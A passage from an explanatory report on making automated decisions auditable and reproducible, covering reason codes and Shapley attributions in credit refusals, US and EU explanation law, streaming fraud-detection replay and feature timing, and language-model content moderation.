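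The rules around the model make a later investigation easier. Solozobov judges that a hybrid system produces three of his six kinds of evidence without extra work, compared with five for a rule engine and one for a learned model with a human reviewer. The hybrid does better than the reviewed model because its thresholds and grounds for referral are written down. His ratings are judgements about typical designs, not measurements of working systems, but they suggest a lender shouldn't remove written rules just because it has added a reviewer.

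### How software produces reasons

Lenders usually explain a refusal with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "late payments" or "high use of card limits". To choose them, software can compare the applicant's points on each line of a scorecard with the average among people who only just passed, and report the lines with the largest gaps. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator, accepts that method in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on refusals.

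An ensemble has no lines to compare, so lenders use attribution methods, which divide the difference between two scores among the inputs. Most derive from the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. The software starts with a reference applicant $r$ who passed and replaces her values with those of the declined applicant $x$, one group of facts at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The movement depends on the order, so the software averages over all possible orders. The resulting contributions $\phi_j$ add up exactly to the difference between the two scores:

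$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(r).$$

With six groups of facts there are 720 orders, but only $2^6 = 64$ different mixtures of the two applicants to score.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed this method for refusal notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which the method misses the most useful reason. A short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method assigns the whole 4 to whichever of the first two facts is added last, so each averages 2, and a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting the card figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting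 either of the facts in the notice. If the card figure was an error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking facts by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Shanklin and colleagues note that if a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason.

The choice of reference applicants matters at least as much. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this in five runs on simulated credit files, each with 400 declined applicants. They compared each one with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then by similarity to the applicant. The main reason given for the decline changed for 32% of applicants. In one case, which they picked because the change was large, the applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her card limit.

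| Contribution to her higher log-odds | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |

The similar near-passers had all paid late too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card borrowing became the main difference. If she were compared with the random group instead, the second reason would be the age of her credit file, even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. This result comes from the interaction that Sudjianto and Burakov built into the simulation. The attribution describes the model correctly, but an applicant would find it baffling.

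The CFPB accepts comparisons with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants, and any other method whose results are "substantially similar". Because a third of main reasons change, a lender that prefers to compare against similar applicants might have trouble meeting that condition. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because a notice should explain why the applicant did not qualify. Whatever the lender chooses, it should fix the comparison group in advance and give it a version number. Otherwise it could try several groups after a refusal and send the most convenient reason.

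### When equally accurate models disagree

The lender could have built many other models from the same loans. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. The applicant at 0.72 is close enough to the threshold that one of these other models could have led to a different decision.

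Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation suggests how large the problem is likely to be, because they knew every applicant's true risk. They measured accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. Their fitted models scored 0.863 to 0.869, and the true risk itself scored 0.865 to 0.870, so hardly any improvement was possible. Yet the typical error for an individual was 0.20 to 0.23 in log-odds, and the applicant is only 0.25 below the review threshold. If two such models made independent errors and one put her at 0.72, the other would send her to review about one time in five. Models fitted to the same data share many of their errors, so the real chance is probably lower.

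The accuracy of two models also limits how often they can disagree. If two yes-or-no models are each right about 90% of people, they can disagree about at most 20% of them, and only if they never make the same mistake. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derived a general limit on disagreement and tested it on predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. Similarly accurate models agreed much more often than the limit required. For the remaining conflicts, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. A lender using this policy would approve more people near the threshold and would have to accept the extra defaults.

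The same credit decision can have different reasons behind it. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the fitted score with the true risk and kept the same comparison group, the main reason changed for about 7% of declined applicants. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a more extreme experiment by Anders and colleagues, in which two credit models made identical predictions on every record. Gender influenced one, while the other relied on income and tax history. A lender therefore can't tell from a model's decisions alone whether its reasons are acceptable.

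Real lenders also lack repayment data on the applicants they rejected. In the simulation, an earlier lending policy accepted 69% of applicants, of whom 3.3% defaulted, compared with 8.7% of all applicants. Two models that look equally good on accepted borrowers could perform very differently on rejected applicants.

The lender can still claim that it treats identical applications identically, but it can less credibly claim that any competent model would have reached the same decision. It could test the second claim by training, say, twenty models of similar accuracy and sending any application on which they disagree for manual review.

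### The duty to explain a refusal

#### United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Lenders must notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal notice must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of the regulation (reproduced by BankersOnline), it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

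According to the CFPB's interpretation, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

The interpretation also covers hybrid systems. If the 40% rule causes the refusal, the notice must name that factor. If a score above 0.90 causes it, the reasons must come from the factors in the model. If the applicant scores between 0.75 and 0.90 and an employee declines her, the notice must draw on both the score and the employee's assessment. A lender can't write a correct notice unless its trace shows which part of the system caused the refusal.

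In 2022, the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 confirmed that these duties apply in full to decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the use of the agency's sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day and described the move as "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

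The withdrawal did not change the regulation or its official interpretation. The CFPB did amend Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the duty to give reasons stayed in place. A safety case should therefore cite the Act, the regulation and the interpretation as the basis for that duty, and no longer cite the circulars as current guidance.

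#### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a woman whose loan application failed after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case thought this argument would leave a gap in protection, since SCHUFA would owe her no explanation and the lender could not give one without knowing how the score worked.

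The Court closed that gap. According to the wording that the law firm Michalsons quotes, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. A lender that buys its scores should therefore list the agency as the model's owner and secure a contractual right to an explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU said more about what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor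 and the intervals within which that value stayed the same.

A scorecard lender could meet that request by sending the applicant its points table and her own bands. A lender with 100 trees would have to send up to 1,600 leaf values, and it could not state fixed intervals because the effect of each fact depends on the others. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm must instead describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

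A lender can produce that kind of explanation for a tree ensemble because it can still replay the decision. It loads the stored model and inputs, changes one fact, and runs the decision again. An applicant who scored 0.78 might learn that she would have avoided review if her card use had been below 30%. This is more than Regulation B requires, and it would have included the card-use figure that the two-reason notice omitted.

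### Language models in underwriting

Some researchers leave the decision to a conventional score and have a language model write the explanation. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026) contains the estimated probability, the decision threshold, the applicant's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, a common form of Shapley attribution. The ranking ignores whether a feature raised or lowered the score, so one of the three may have counted in the applicant's favour. The prompt also includes protected attributes, with a statement that the scoring model did not use them. An American lender that adopted this design would need to check each draft against the list of actual reasons before sending it, because a notice may not cite a factor that the lender never scored.

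Kubam (2024), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous, Explainable, and Real-Time Credit Risk Decision-Making*, proposes handing the whole process to a group of agents that collect data, score applicants, decide and write explanations. Kubam reports 94.2% accuracy against 87.6% for conventional machine learning, but names no dataset, so the comparison is weak evidence. The design also adjusts its own approval threshold $\tau$ after each round of repayment results:

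$$\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \eta\,(\text{Loss}_t - \text{Loss}_{t-1}).$$

The system approves anyone whose chance of default is below the threshold $\tau$. Unless $\eta$ is negative, rising losses raise the threshold, so the lender approves riskier applicants. The system refers an applicant for review only if her chance of default exactly equals the threshold, which would almost never happen. A reviewer can find both problems in a few minutes because Kubam wrote the decision rule as a formula.

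## Deciding on live data streams: payment fraud

A payment firm has to decide in a fraction of a second, whereas a lender can take days over an application. Many of the payment firm's inputs are values it has just computed from other payments. Its fraud system is usually still a hybrid with only a few possible actions, but the score depends on a stored history that changes with every new payment. As a result, the firm may be unable to reproduce a decision minutes after making it.

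### From payment to decision

Suppose a customer pays £300 in an online shop. The payment firm's system goes through six steps:

1. It receives the event, a message that gives the card, amount, shop, device and time.
2. It fetches the stored history of that card, device and shop.
3. It computes features over time windows, such as the number of payments on the card in the last hour.
4. The model turns the features into a score, say 0.72.
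5. Written rules compare the score with the thresholds. Review starts at 0.75, so the payment passes.
6. The system accepts the payment, writes a log entry and adds the payment to the card's history.

Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from about 2023, describes Radar, the payment company's fraud detection system. Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, then allows it, blocks it or sends it for extra checks. It wrongly blocks about 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked purchases, so even if Radar blocked every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

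Retrieving the history behind a decision can take most of the computing time. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) timed each stage of a system that looks for money laundering in instant euro payments. The median decision took 2.7 milliseconds. Fetching the features typically took 1.8 milliseconds, and running the model took 0.4.

Firms save time by computing part of the history in advance. Stripe's *Shepherd* describes a feature system that keeps running subtotals and combines them when a payment arrives. Its first use was a fraud model with over 200 features, and 99% of its streaming updates took effect within 150 milliseconds. Computing more in advance makes the values faster to read but can leave them further out of date.

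Some streaming engines refresh an hourly count only every few minutes. A thief could then make eight payments between two refreshes while the count stayed at zero. *Railgun* (2021), which presents an engine built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, requires exact values at every payment and an answer within 250 milliseconds for 99.9% of them.

### When a payment happened and when it arrived

*Streaming Analytics*, part of the documentation for the widely used streaming program Apache Flink, distinguishes event time, when something happened according to the device that recorded it, from processing time, when a particular part of the system handles it. The two are usually a fraction of a second apart, but a card terminal on a plane may store payments and send them after landing.

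Suppose the card used for the £300 purchase made two other payments that day.

| Payment | Happened | Reached the system |
|---|---|---|
| £40 in a shop | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| £60 on a plane | 12:20 | 12:50 |
| £300 online | 12:40 | 12:40 |

At 12:40 the system counts one earlier payment in the past hour, scores the purchase at 0.72 and accepts it. The next day an analyst recomputes the count from the full database, which now includes the payment from the plane, and gets 2. If that raises the score to 0.78, the recomputed decision is "review", even though nothing malfunctioned. The counts differ because the payment from the plane was made before 12:40 but reached the firm after the original decision.

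Apache Flink handles late events with a watermark, an assertion that the stream is probably complete up to a given time. A program can hold back its result until the watermark passes, which makes the result much easier to reproduce. This works well for a report on yesterday's sales, but a shop can't keep a customer waiting for data that won't arrive until a plane lands.

Arrival order can change a program's output even when no event is very late. *Fault Tolerance for Stream Processing Engines* (2016) gives the example of a program that merges several streams in order of arrival. The program isn't deterministic, because network delays can change that order from run to run. Sorting by event time can restore determinism, but a live system can sort only the events it has already received.

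### The point-in-time condition

When the firm trains its model on old payments, it has to compute each feature as it stood at the time of the payment. If the hourly count for a stolen card includes payments the thief made afterwards, the model learns from information it will never have in live use. It then performs very well in tests but badly in production.

Abolfadl states the condition that rules this out. Let $e$ be a payment at time $t$, $E$ the full set of payments, and $f$ a feature:

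$$f(e, E) = f\big(e, \{e' \in E : \text{time}(e') < t\}\big).$$

Adding, deleting or changing any payment at or after $t$ must leave the feature unchanged. A count over a window of length $W$ therefore includes payments with $t - W \le \text{time}(e') < t$. It leaves out the payment being scored and any other payment in the same millisecond.

The analyst's count of 2 satisfies this condition because the payment on the plane happened at 12:20. To get the live value of 1, the analyst also has to exclude payments that reached the system after the decision. A training set built on event time alone would contain slightly better information than the live system gets.

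*Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (Li, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this in a design for Microsoft's feature store, a database that computes and serves features. The lookup takes the most recent value from before the event, allowing for the expected delay in the data. Stripe similarly builds the delay of its slower batch features into its training data.

Labels need the same care, because investigators may not confirm a fraud until weeks later. Rivoire, a Stripe engineering manager, says in the talk *Define Once, Evaluate Anywhere* that mistakes about when a feature or label became available can make models look unrealistically accurate.

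### What a replay needs

A firm might try to recover an old feature value from its feature store. In the design Li and colleagues describe, each record has an event time and a creation time. Suppose the store computes a card's total for Monday and then for Tuesday, and later corrects Monday's total because a payment arrived late. The offline store, which supplies training data, keeps all three records, but the online store, which supplies live decisions, keeps only Tuesday's.

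An investigator who asks for Monday's latest total gets the corrected figure, although the system scored Tuesday's payments with the uncorrected one. The creation times help show that the correction came later, but a value may take a while to get from the computation to the online store. Li and colleagues leave this delay out of their example. The only sure way to know which value the model received is to store it when the payment is scored.

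Logging the features used for each payment takes fairly little storage. A thousand four-byte values take up 4 kilobytes, so ten million payments a day would need about 40 gigabytes a day before compression. Felipe Almeida, on the engineering blog of the Brazilian bank Nubank, treats a log of the features used in every live run as a prerequisite for finding errors.

Like the lender with its hybrid system, the firm also needs to record the versions of the model, threshold, rules and code. The code version matters even when the model stays the same, because a new release might replace missing values with zero where the old one left them blank. With all of these, the firm can replay the £300 payment and get the same score, 0.72, and the same decision, "accept", even if the card's history has since changed.

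Abolfadl's system records the model version, the code revision, a fingerprint of the feature set and any explanation it gave at the moment of decision. It links its log entries by fingerprint to expose tampering. Nobody can recover the feature values from their fingerprint, so a firm should log the values themselves as well. To avoid delaying the payment, the system writes to disk separately from the decision, so a crash before the write finishes could leave an accepted payment with no log entry.

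### KONTOGRAPH: three bugs and a file conversion

KONTOGRAPH, published in August 2026, is a useful test of these ideas because Abolfadl reports several errors that ordinary checks had missed. EU law requires banks in the euro area to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, so they can't wait for an overnight search for money laundering. Abolfadl set a limit of 200 milliseconds for 99% of decisions, and the system met it at about 8 milliseconds.

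Abolfadl simulated all the data, which cover 1,562,860 payments between 6,576 accounts over 270 days. Criminals made 2,995 of the payments. The same person designed the criminals' behaviour and the detector, so we can learn little about a real bank from the detection rates. The software errors are better evidence because they do not depend on how realistic the payments are.

Abolfadl wrote each of 29 features once and had software translate it into three programs, for historical data, streaming and live scoring. One set of tests generated random payment histories and checked that the historical and live programs gave identical values. Another replaced every payment from time $t$ onwards with different ones and checked that no earlier value moved. The tests found three defects that had passed code review:

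- An account's first payment appeared to have one predecessor. The database query counted an empty row as a payment.
- The live program used the same key for an account as payer and as payee, so a request for outgoing payments could return incoming ones.
- A running total could not leave out payments made in the same millisecond as the one being scored.

Abolfadl describes all three as point-in-time violations and writes that each would have inflated the reported performance. Only the last clearly lets in payments from the wrong time. The other two produce a false history. Changing later events in the test would not have removed the invented first payment, so presumably the comparison between programs exposed it. This is a reason to run both kinds of test.

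Abolfadl converted the finished tree ensemble to ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, and ran both versions on 303,129 test payments.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean change in score | $7.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Decisions changed | 774 (0.26%) |
| Alerts from the original | 6,458 |
| Alerts from the converted version | 7,232 (12% more) |

The original version adds up the trees' values with about 16 significant digits, and the converted version with about seven. The alert threshold was only 0.000398, so a small rounding difference could move a score across it. The rise in alerts equals the number of changed decisions, so every change added an alert. Tree ensembles often give many payments exactly the same score, so a group of payments just below the threshold may have crossed it together.

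A 12% increase in alerts is serious for a team that can investigate 200 a day, and the average score would not have revealed it. Abolfadl kept the original format in use and argues that a converted model counts as a new one until someone has compared its decisions with the original's at the live threshold. Almeida advises engineers to ignore tiny rounding differences between training and live features because they rarely affect the output. That advice is reasonable for a daily dashboard but too lax for approving a release.

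Averages were also misleading about performance at the limit of 200 alerts a day. Adding information about the network of accounts to the tree ensemble nearly tripled a standard measure of how well it ranked payments, from 0.0053 to 0.0144. But at the alert limit, it caught 80% of the confirmed criminal payments instead of 91%, and its expected cost was 2.6 times as high. A neural network that also kept a memory of each account reached 0.1717 on the same measure, but Abolfadl never put it into the live system. These comparisons are rough because the test set contained only 44 confirmed criminal payments.

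### Old values and skipped updates

A feature can obey the point-in-time condition and still be too old to be useful. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, gives limits on its age. Let $L$ be the delay before an event reaches the feature computation, $W$ the interval between refreshes and $d$ the delay in reading the value. Then

$$L + d \;\le\; \text{age} \;\le\; L + W + d.$$

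The slowest feature in Rajula's simulation had a 15-second delay and refreshed every 10 seconds, so its value was always at least 15 seconds old. If a decision requires data no more than 12 seconds old, no choice of backup value will make that feature fresh enough, and an engineer can work this out before launch.

Rajula tried replacing each value that was too old with the last acceptable one. With the age limit just above the calculated minimum for the features, 0.4% of decisions differed from those based on perfectly current data, but 92% differed with the limit just below it. In a version built on real streaming and database software, the share jumped at the same point, but only from zero to 35%. The payments were synthetic, and the decision rule was a simple threshold. Waiting for fresh values kept errors below 2.4%, but with tight limits it added several seconds, which is longer than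 a payment firm can wait.

Feedzai's researchers propose leaving some updates out on purpose. In the design that Peres, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Inference from State Updates in Low-Latency Feature Engines via Probabilistic Thinning*, describe, the system scores every payment, but a random draw decides whether it adds the payment to the stored history. If the firm allows $\Lambda$ updates a minute and payments arrive at an estimated rate $\hat\lambda$, the basic rule sets the probability of an update at

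$$p = \min(1, \Lambda/\hat\lambda).$$

Suppose a busy shop takes 20 payments in a minute and the firm allows one update. Each payment has a 5% chance of entering the history, and each one that does counts as 20. The estimated count is right on average, but there is a 36% chance that the history shows no payments. Repeating the draws for the same minute could give a count of 0, 20 or 40.

Storing only some updates can still be a sensible trade-off. On real fraud data, a setting that stored only 6.7% of updates caught about 8 percentage points more fraud at the same false alarm rate. Peres and colleagues suggest that randomly omitting updates stops very busy accounts from dominating the model. Storing under 1% lowered the detection rate by about 6 points, and the heavier cuts also worsened results on a synthetic card dataset.

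They acknowledge that audit or legal reporting may not permit skipped updates, and suggest keeping a complete history alongside the sampled one. An investigator could use the complete history to see how many payments the shop really took, but not what count the model received, so the firm still has to store the served value or the result of every draw.

*Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) uses the same remedy in Styx, a system that recovers from crashes by replaying events. Styx can log each random number and reuse it during the replay. For a call to an outside service, it logs a unique key before the call and stores the response afterward. If it crashes in between, it can repeat the call with the same key, and the service will return the same answer without acting twice.

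### Thresholds and models that adjust themselves

Many fraud systems also change their own settings. Zhong's self-adjusting cut-off is a simple example. Aparício and colleagues used a search program to switch fraud rules off and change their priorities. The program maintained performance with about half of the original rules for one client and about a fifth for another. The search involves chance, so a second run might choose different rules. But once the firm has stored the chosen rules, the decisions they produce are as repeatable as before.

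The danger in such automation is a badly stated goal. An early version of KONTOGRAPH counted each detected crime as income. As a result, the program that set the threshold chose one that caught 2.7% of criminal payments over one that caught 97%. Abolfadl noticed the problem and corrected the cost formula, but a live system that set its own threshold could have stopped almost all alerts while following its instructions exactly. Restricting the threshold to a fixed range would at least limit the damage.

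Online learning changes the model itself after each new label. In a simple model with weights $w$, features $x$ and an estimated chance of fraud $p$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - p)\,x,$$

where $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Two identical payments a second apart can get different scores because a label arrived in between.

Every update effectively creates a new model version. If a model has a million weights and learns from ten labels a second, storing every version would take about 3.5 terabytes a day. The firm can instead store the weights once a night and log each update in order, then rebuild the version it needs. That fails if several computers update the weights at once and nobody records the order, because each update depends on the weights left by the previous one.

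Scheduled retraining is easier to audit because it produces separate versions with clear start dates. According to Nubank's *Building and Maintaining Internal Tools for DS/ML teams*, the bank has retrained models automatically for years.

Under each of these mechanisms, the same served features, model, threshold and code give the same decision. The mechanisms differ in whether the firm can rebuild those inputs from the raw payments and labels.

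| Mechanism | Effect | What the firm must record to rebuild the ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Dearer replay | When each payment arrived |
| Stale features, fixed refresh times | Dearer replay | The timetable and the delays |
| Stale features, refresh depends on server load | Breaks determinism | When each refresh took effect and which payments it covered |
| Sampled updates | Breaks determinism | The result of every draw |
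| Automatic threshold changes | Dearer replay | Each threshold and its start time |
| Online learning, one update at a time | Dearer replay | Starting weights and every update in order |
| Online learning, parallel updates in no recorded order | Breaks determinism | The weights used for each decision |

A firm that stores everything that went into each decision can replay that decision in all of these cases. Determinism still matters for testing changes. To find out how last month would have gone with a different feature, the firm has to rebuild the history, and with sampled updates it could get a different answer each time unless it reuses the original draws.

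### Is the validated model the running model?

A payment firm's safety case might include the claim that the model now running is the one its validators tested. The firm can prove part of this claim by comparing fingerprints of the two model files. But the validators tested the model together with a set of features, and the live system may compute those features differently.

Almeida gives several examples of mismatches between how a model is developed and how it runs live. A data scientist counts purchases over 30 days, while the live program counts them over 15. A feature that should cover the last 24 hours covers only the time since midnight. A fraud model built for online purchases is used to score purchases in shops. None of these mismatches would change the model file. A check at launch is not enough either, because Almeida finds that most later mismatches come from changes in other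 teams' services that supply the features.

KONTOGRAPH's file conversion shows that even the model can change between validation and use. The claim therefore has to cover the model, feature code, file format, rules and threshold as one numbered release. Before launch, the firm can run that release on live payments without acting on its output, and compare its decisions with those of the validated version. After launch, it can recompute a sample of features every day and compare them with the values the live system used. The recomputation should leave out payments that arrived after the decision, or they will cause false mismatches that hide real errors.

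The claim also assumes that the fraud check is running. In late August 2025, German banks received large numbers of unauthorised direct debits from PayPal. BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* cites a report in the Süddeutsche Zeitung that PayPal's fraud filter had failed and passed unchecked debits to banks along with legitimate ones. The newspaper put the blocked payments at about €10 billion. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) cites a banking source who told Reuters that the sum was between hundreds of millions and billions. In its statement, PayPal called the incident a temporary service interruption and said it had identified the cause, but did not name it.

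According to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*, the banks' fraud systems responded by stopping all PayPal transactions. Days later, one payment processor was still checking payments by hand to avoid booking them twice, and the retailer Otto had suspended PayPal payments. The banks' systems worked as a safeguard outside PayPal, but a crude one, since they also stopped legitimate purchases.

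PayPal's model could not help with payments that never reached it, however accurate it was. A firm needs separate evidence that every payment gets a score. One option is a gate that blocks any payment without a recent score from the current release. The gate would also block honest customers during an outage, so the firm has to decide how to handle payments when that happens.

### Does a review cover the months until the next one?

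Many firms validate a model quarterly or yearly and rely on the result in between. That is reasonable for a rule engine with a frozen version, but a streaming system can get much worse without a new release.

Rajula showed this by increasing the number of accounts in a simulation while leaving the software and age limits alone. The computers that refreshed the features could handle 20 jobs a second. Below that rate, 0.4% of decisions were wrong. When jobs arrived faster, they queued up, the features grew old, and the share of wrong decisions rose to 92%. A validator who tested such a system in a quiet month would have approved it, but it could then have failed during the Christmas sales.

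Test conditions can also hide the problem. In Rajula's original simulation, one feature never exceeded its age limit, but on real software it exceeded the limit in 60% of requests. The simulation had always read the feature just after it was updated. When Rajula randomized the reading times, the simulated figure also came to 60%.

Failures like these may not produce an error message. In another article, Almeida warns that a model with a broken feature can silently keep returning wrong predictions. A system that handles ten payments a second would process about 39 million in 45 days, so a fault that starts in the middle of a quarter and isn't found until the review at its end can affect all of them.

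The argument from periodic review therefore fails for streaming systems unless the firm adds conditions. The validators can state the limits within which their results apply, such as the maximum age of each feature, the highest payment rate tested and the permitted range for the threshold. The firm then continuously checks that the system stays within these limits and decides in advance what to do if it doesn't, such as returning to the last approved threshold or sending more payments for review. Each automatically retrained model also needs its own test before it goes live, because the last review covered an older version.

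Changes in fraudsters' behavior are harder to cover in this way, because fraudsters can change their methods while every technical measure stays in range. Aparício and colleagues illustrate how a rule whose alerts are mostly correct at first can end up flagging only legitimate payments. The change may not show up in customers' disputes until weeks later. Analysts who review alerts can notice it sooner, but only among the payments that the system still flags.

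## Letting a language model apply a written policy: content moderation

Fraud systems mostly process numbers, while a moderation system has to interpret sentences and pictures. Platforms increasingly give that job to a language model and include the moderation policy in its instructions. The possible outcomes are still few: the platform can keep a post, label it, limit how many people see it, or remove it. Anyone can still read the policy. But nobody can list which posts the system will remove, and the same post may get a different result on a second run.

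### From word lists to written policies

Suppose someone writes "Tell me how it ends and I'll kill you" under a film review, on a platform that forbids threats but allows obvious jokes.

An early filter would search the comment for forbidden words. A filter that forbids "kill" would also remove any review that names the film *Kill Bill*. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that users could get around such filters with minor alterations. Platforms check images in a similar way, using software that reduces each image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known forbidden images. To catch slightly edited copies, the system might accept two 256-bit hashes as a match if they differ in no more than 30 bits.

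Trained classifiers came next. Annotators label thousands of posts according to written guidelines, and a model learns to imitate their labels. It might score the film comment 0.64 for "threat", and a rule would compare that score with a threshold, as in the lender's hybrid system. If the platform later decides to permit joking threats, many of its old labels become wrong, and Palla and colleagues point out that relabelling old data is often impractical.

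With a language model, the platform edits the policy text instead. The model receives a prompt containing the policy, the post and the permitted answers.

| Method | What a reviewer can read | What settles a doubtful case | How to correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Every forbidden word | Whether the word appears | Edit the list |
| Image matching | Every banked image | The distance between two fingerprints | Delete the image from the bank |
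| Trained classifier | Guidelines and labelled posts | Learned weights and a threshold | Relabel and retrain, or move the threshold |
| Language model | The policy text | The model's reading of the text | Reword the policy, then recheck other posts |

Meta announced in January 2025 that it had started using language models for a second opinion on some posts before taking action. A few months later, it reported that the models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) connects the wider move to language models to the retirement of Perspective API, a popular service that scored comments for toxicity.

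The gain in accuracy can be large. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation, which combines a commercial classifier with human moderators. On 1,000 random posts, Bluesky's system found 12% of the violations, and every post it flagged was a violation. Gemini 3.5, which had the full policy in its prompt, found 67% of the violations, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.22 for Bluesky's system and 0.60 for Gemini 3.5.

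Whether that is an improvement depends on what the platform does with a flagged post. About 27 in every thousand random posts broke the rules. The model would find 18 of them and wrongly flag about 15 legitimate posts, while the existing system would find 3 and flag no legitimate ones. A platform with a million posts a day could hardly remove everything the model flagged, because that would delete about 15,000 legitimate posts daily.

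The platform can still guarantee that the system does nothing outside its short list of actions. Palla and colleagues used constrained decoding, where the surrounding program limits the model to the listed answers. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) merely asked for answers in a set format, and could not read Gemini 3 Flash's baseline verdicts in 55 of 300 cases. Either way, the platform needs a default for posts that get no valid answer.

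### One wrong entry in an image bank

A deterministic system with a complete list of forbidden images can still repeat a mistake on a large scale. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon depicting police violence that resembled the national police crest. Meta, which owns Facebook, wrongly added the cartoon to one of its image banks, and its software removed copies across the platform. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

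According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of the appeals succeeded, yet Meta left it in the bank until the case reached the Board. The 98% covers only people who appealed, so it isn't an error rate for all the removals. But nearly all of them were probably wrong, because the cartoon should not have been in the bank. The four or five appeals that failed may have done so because reviewers disagreed about the same picture, or because some users had added text that broke another rule.

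The software worked as designed each time, and replaying any removal would have given the same result. Meta had no process for correcting the bank after successful appeals. A rule that suspended any entry after five successful appeals, for example, would have stopped the removals early. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of false alarms. Outsiders could hardly have found the faulty entry. The advocacy group CDT (2022) complained in its comment on the case that Meta published little about the bank.

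Meta could stop all further removals of the cartoon by deleting one entry. If a language model misreads the same cartoon, the platform instead has to change the policy text, the model or the rules around it, and any of these changes can alter decisions about unrelated posts.

### Why a readable policy is not an enumerable one

The system's decision is $d = M(\pi, x)$, where $\pi$ is the policy text, $x$ is the post and $M$ is the model. A rule engine also needs a program to apply its rules, but that program gives each rule a fixed meaning, such as comparing two numbers to apply "over 40%". In the moderation system, a neural network with billions of weights determines what counts as an "obvious joke". Someone who reads $\pi$ learns what the platform asked for, but has to run $M$ to find out what will happen to a particular post.

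A moderation policy is hard to check for gaps and conflicts mainly because its terms are imprecise, and its length matters much less. Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules in 3,014 words, and counted 26,298 words in Meta's. If each of the 177 rules were a yes-or-no condition, there would be about $2 \times 10^{53}$ combinations, but an analyst could still check them with the methods that work for large decision tables. Those methods need a precise test for each condition, and nobody has written one for whether a post is "rude".

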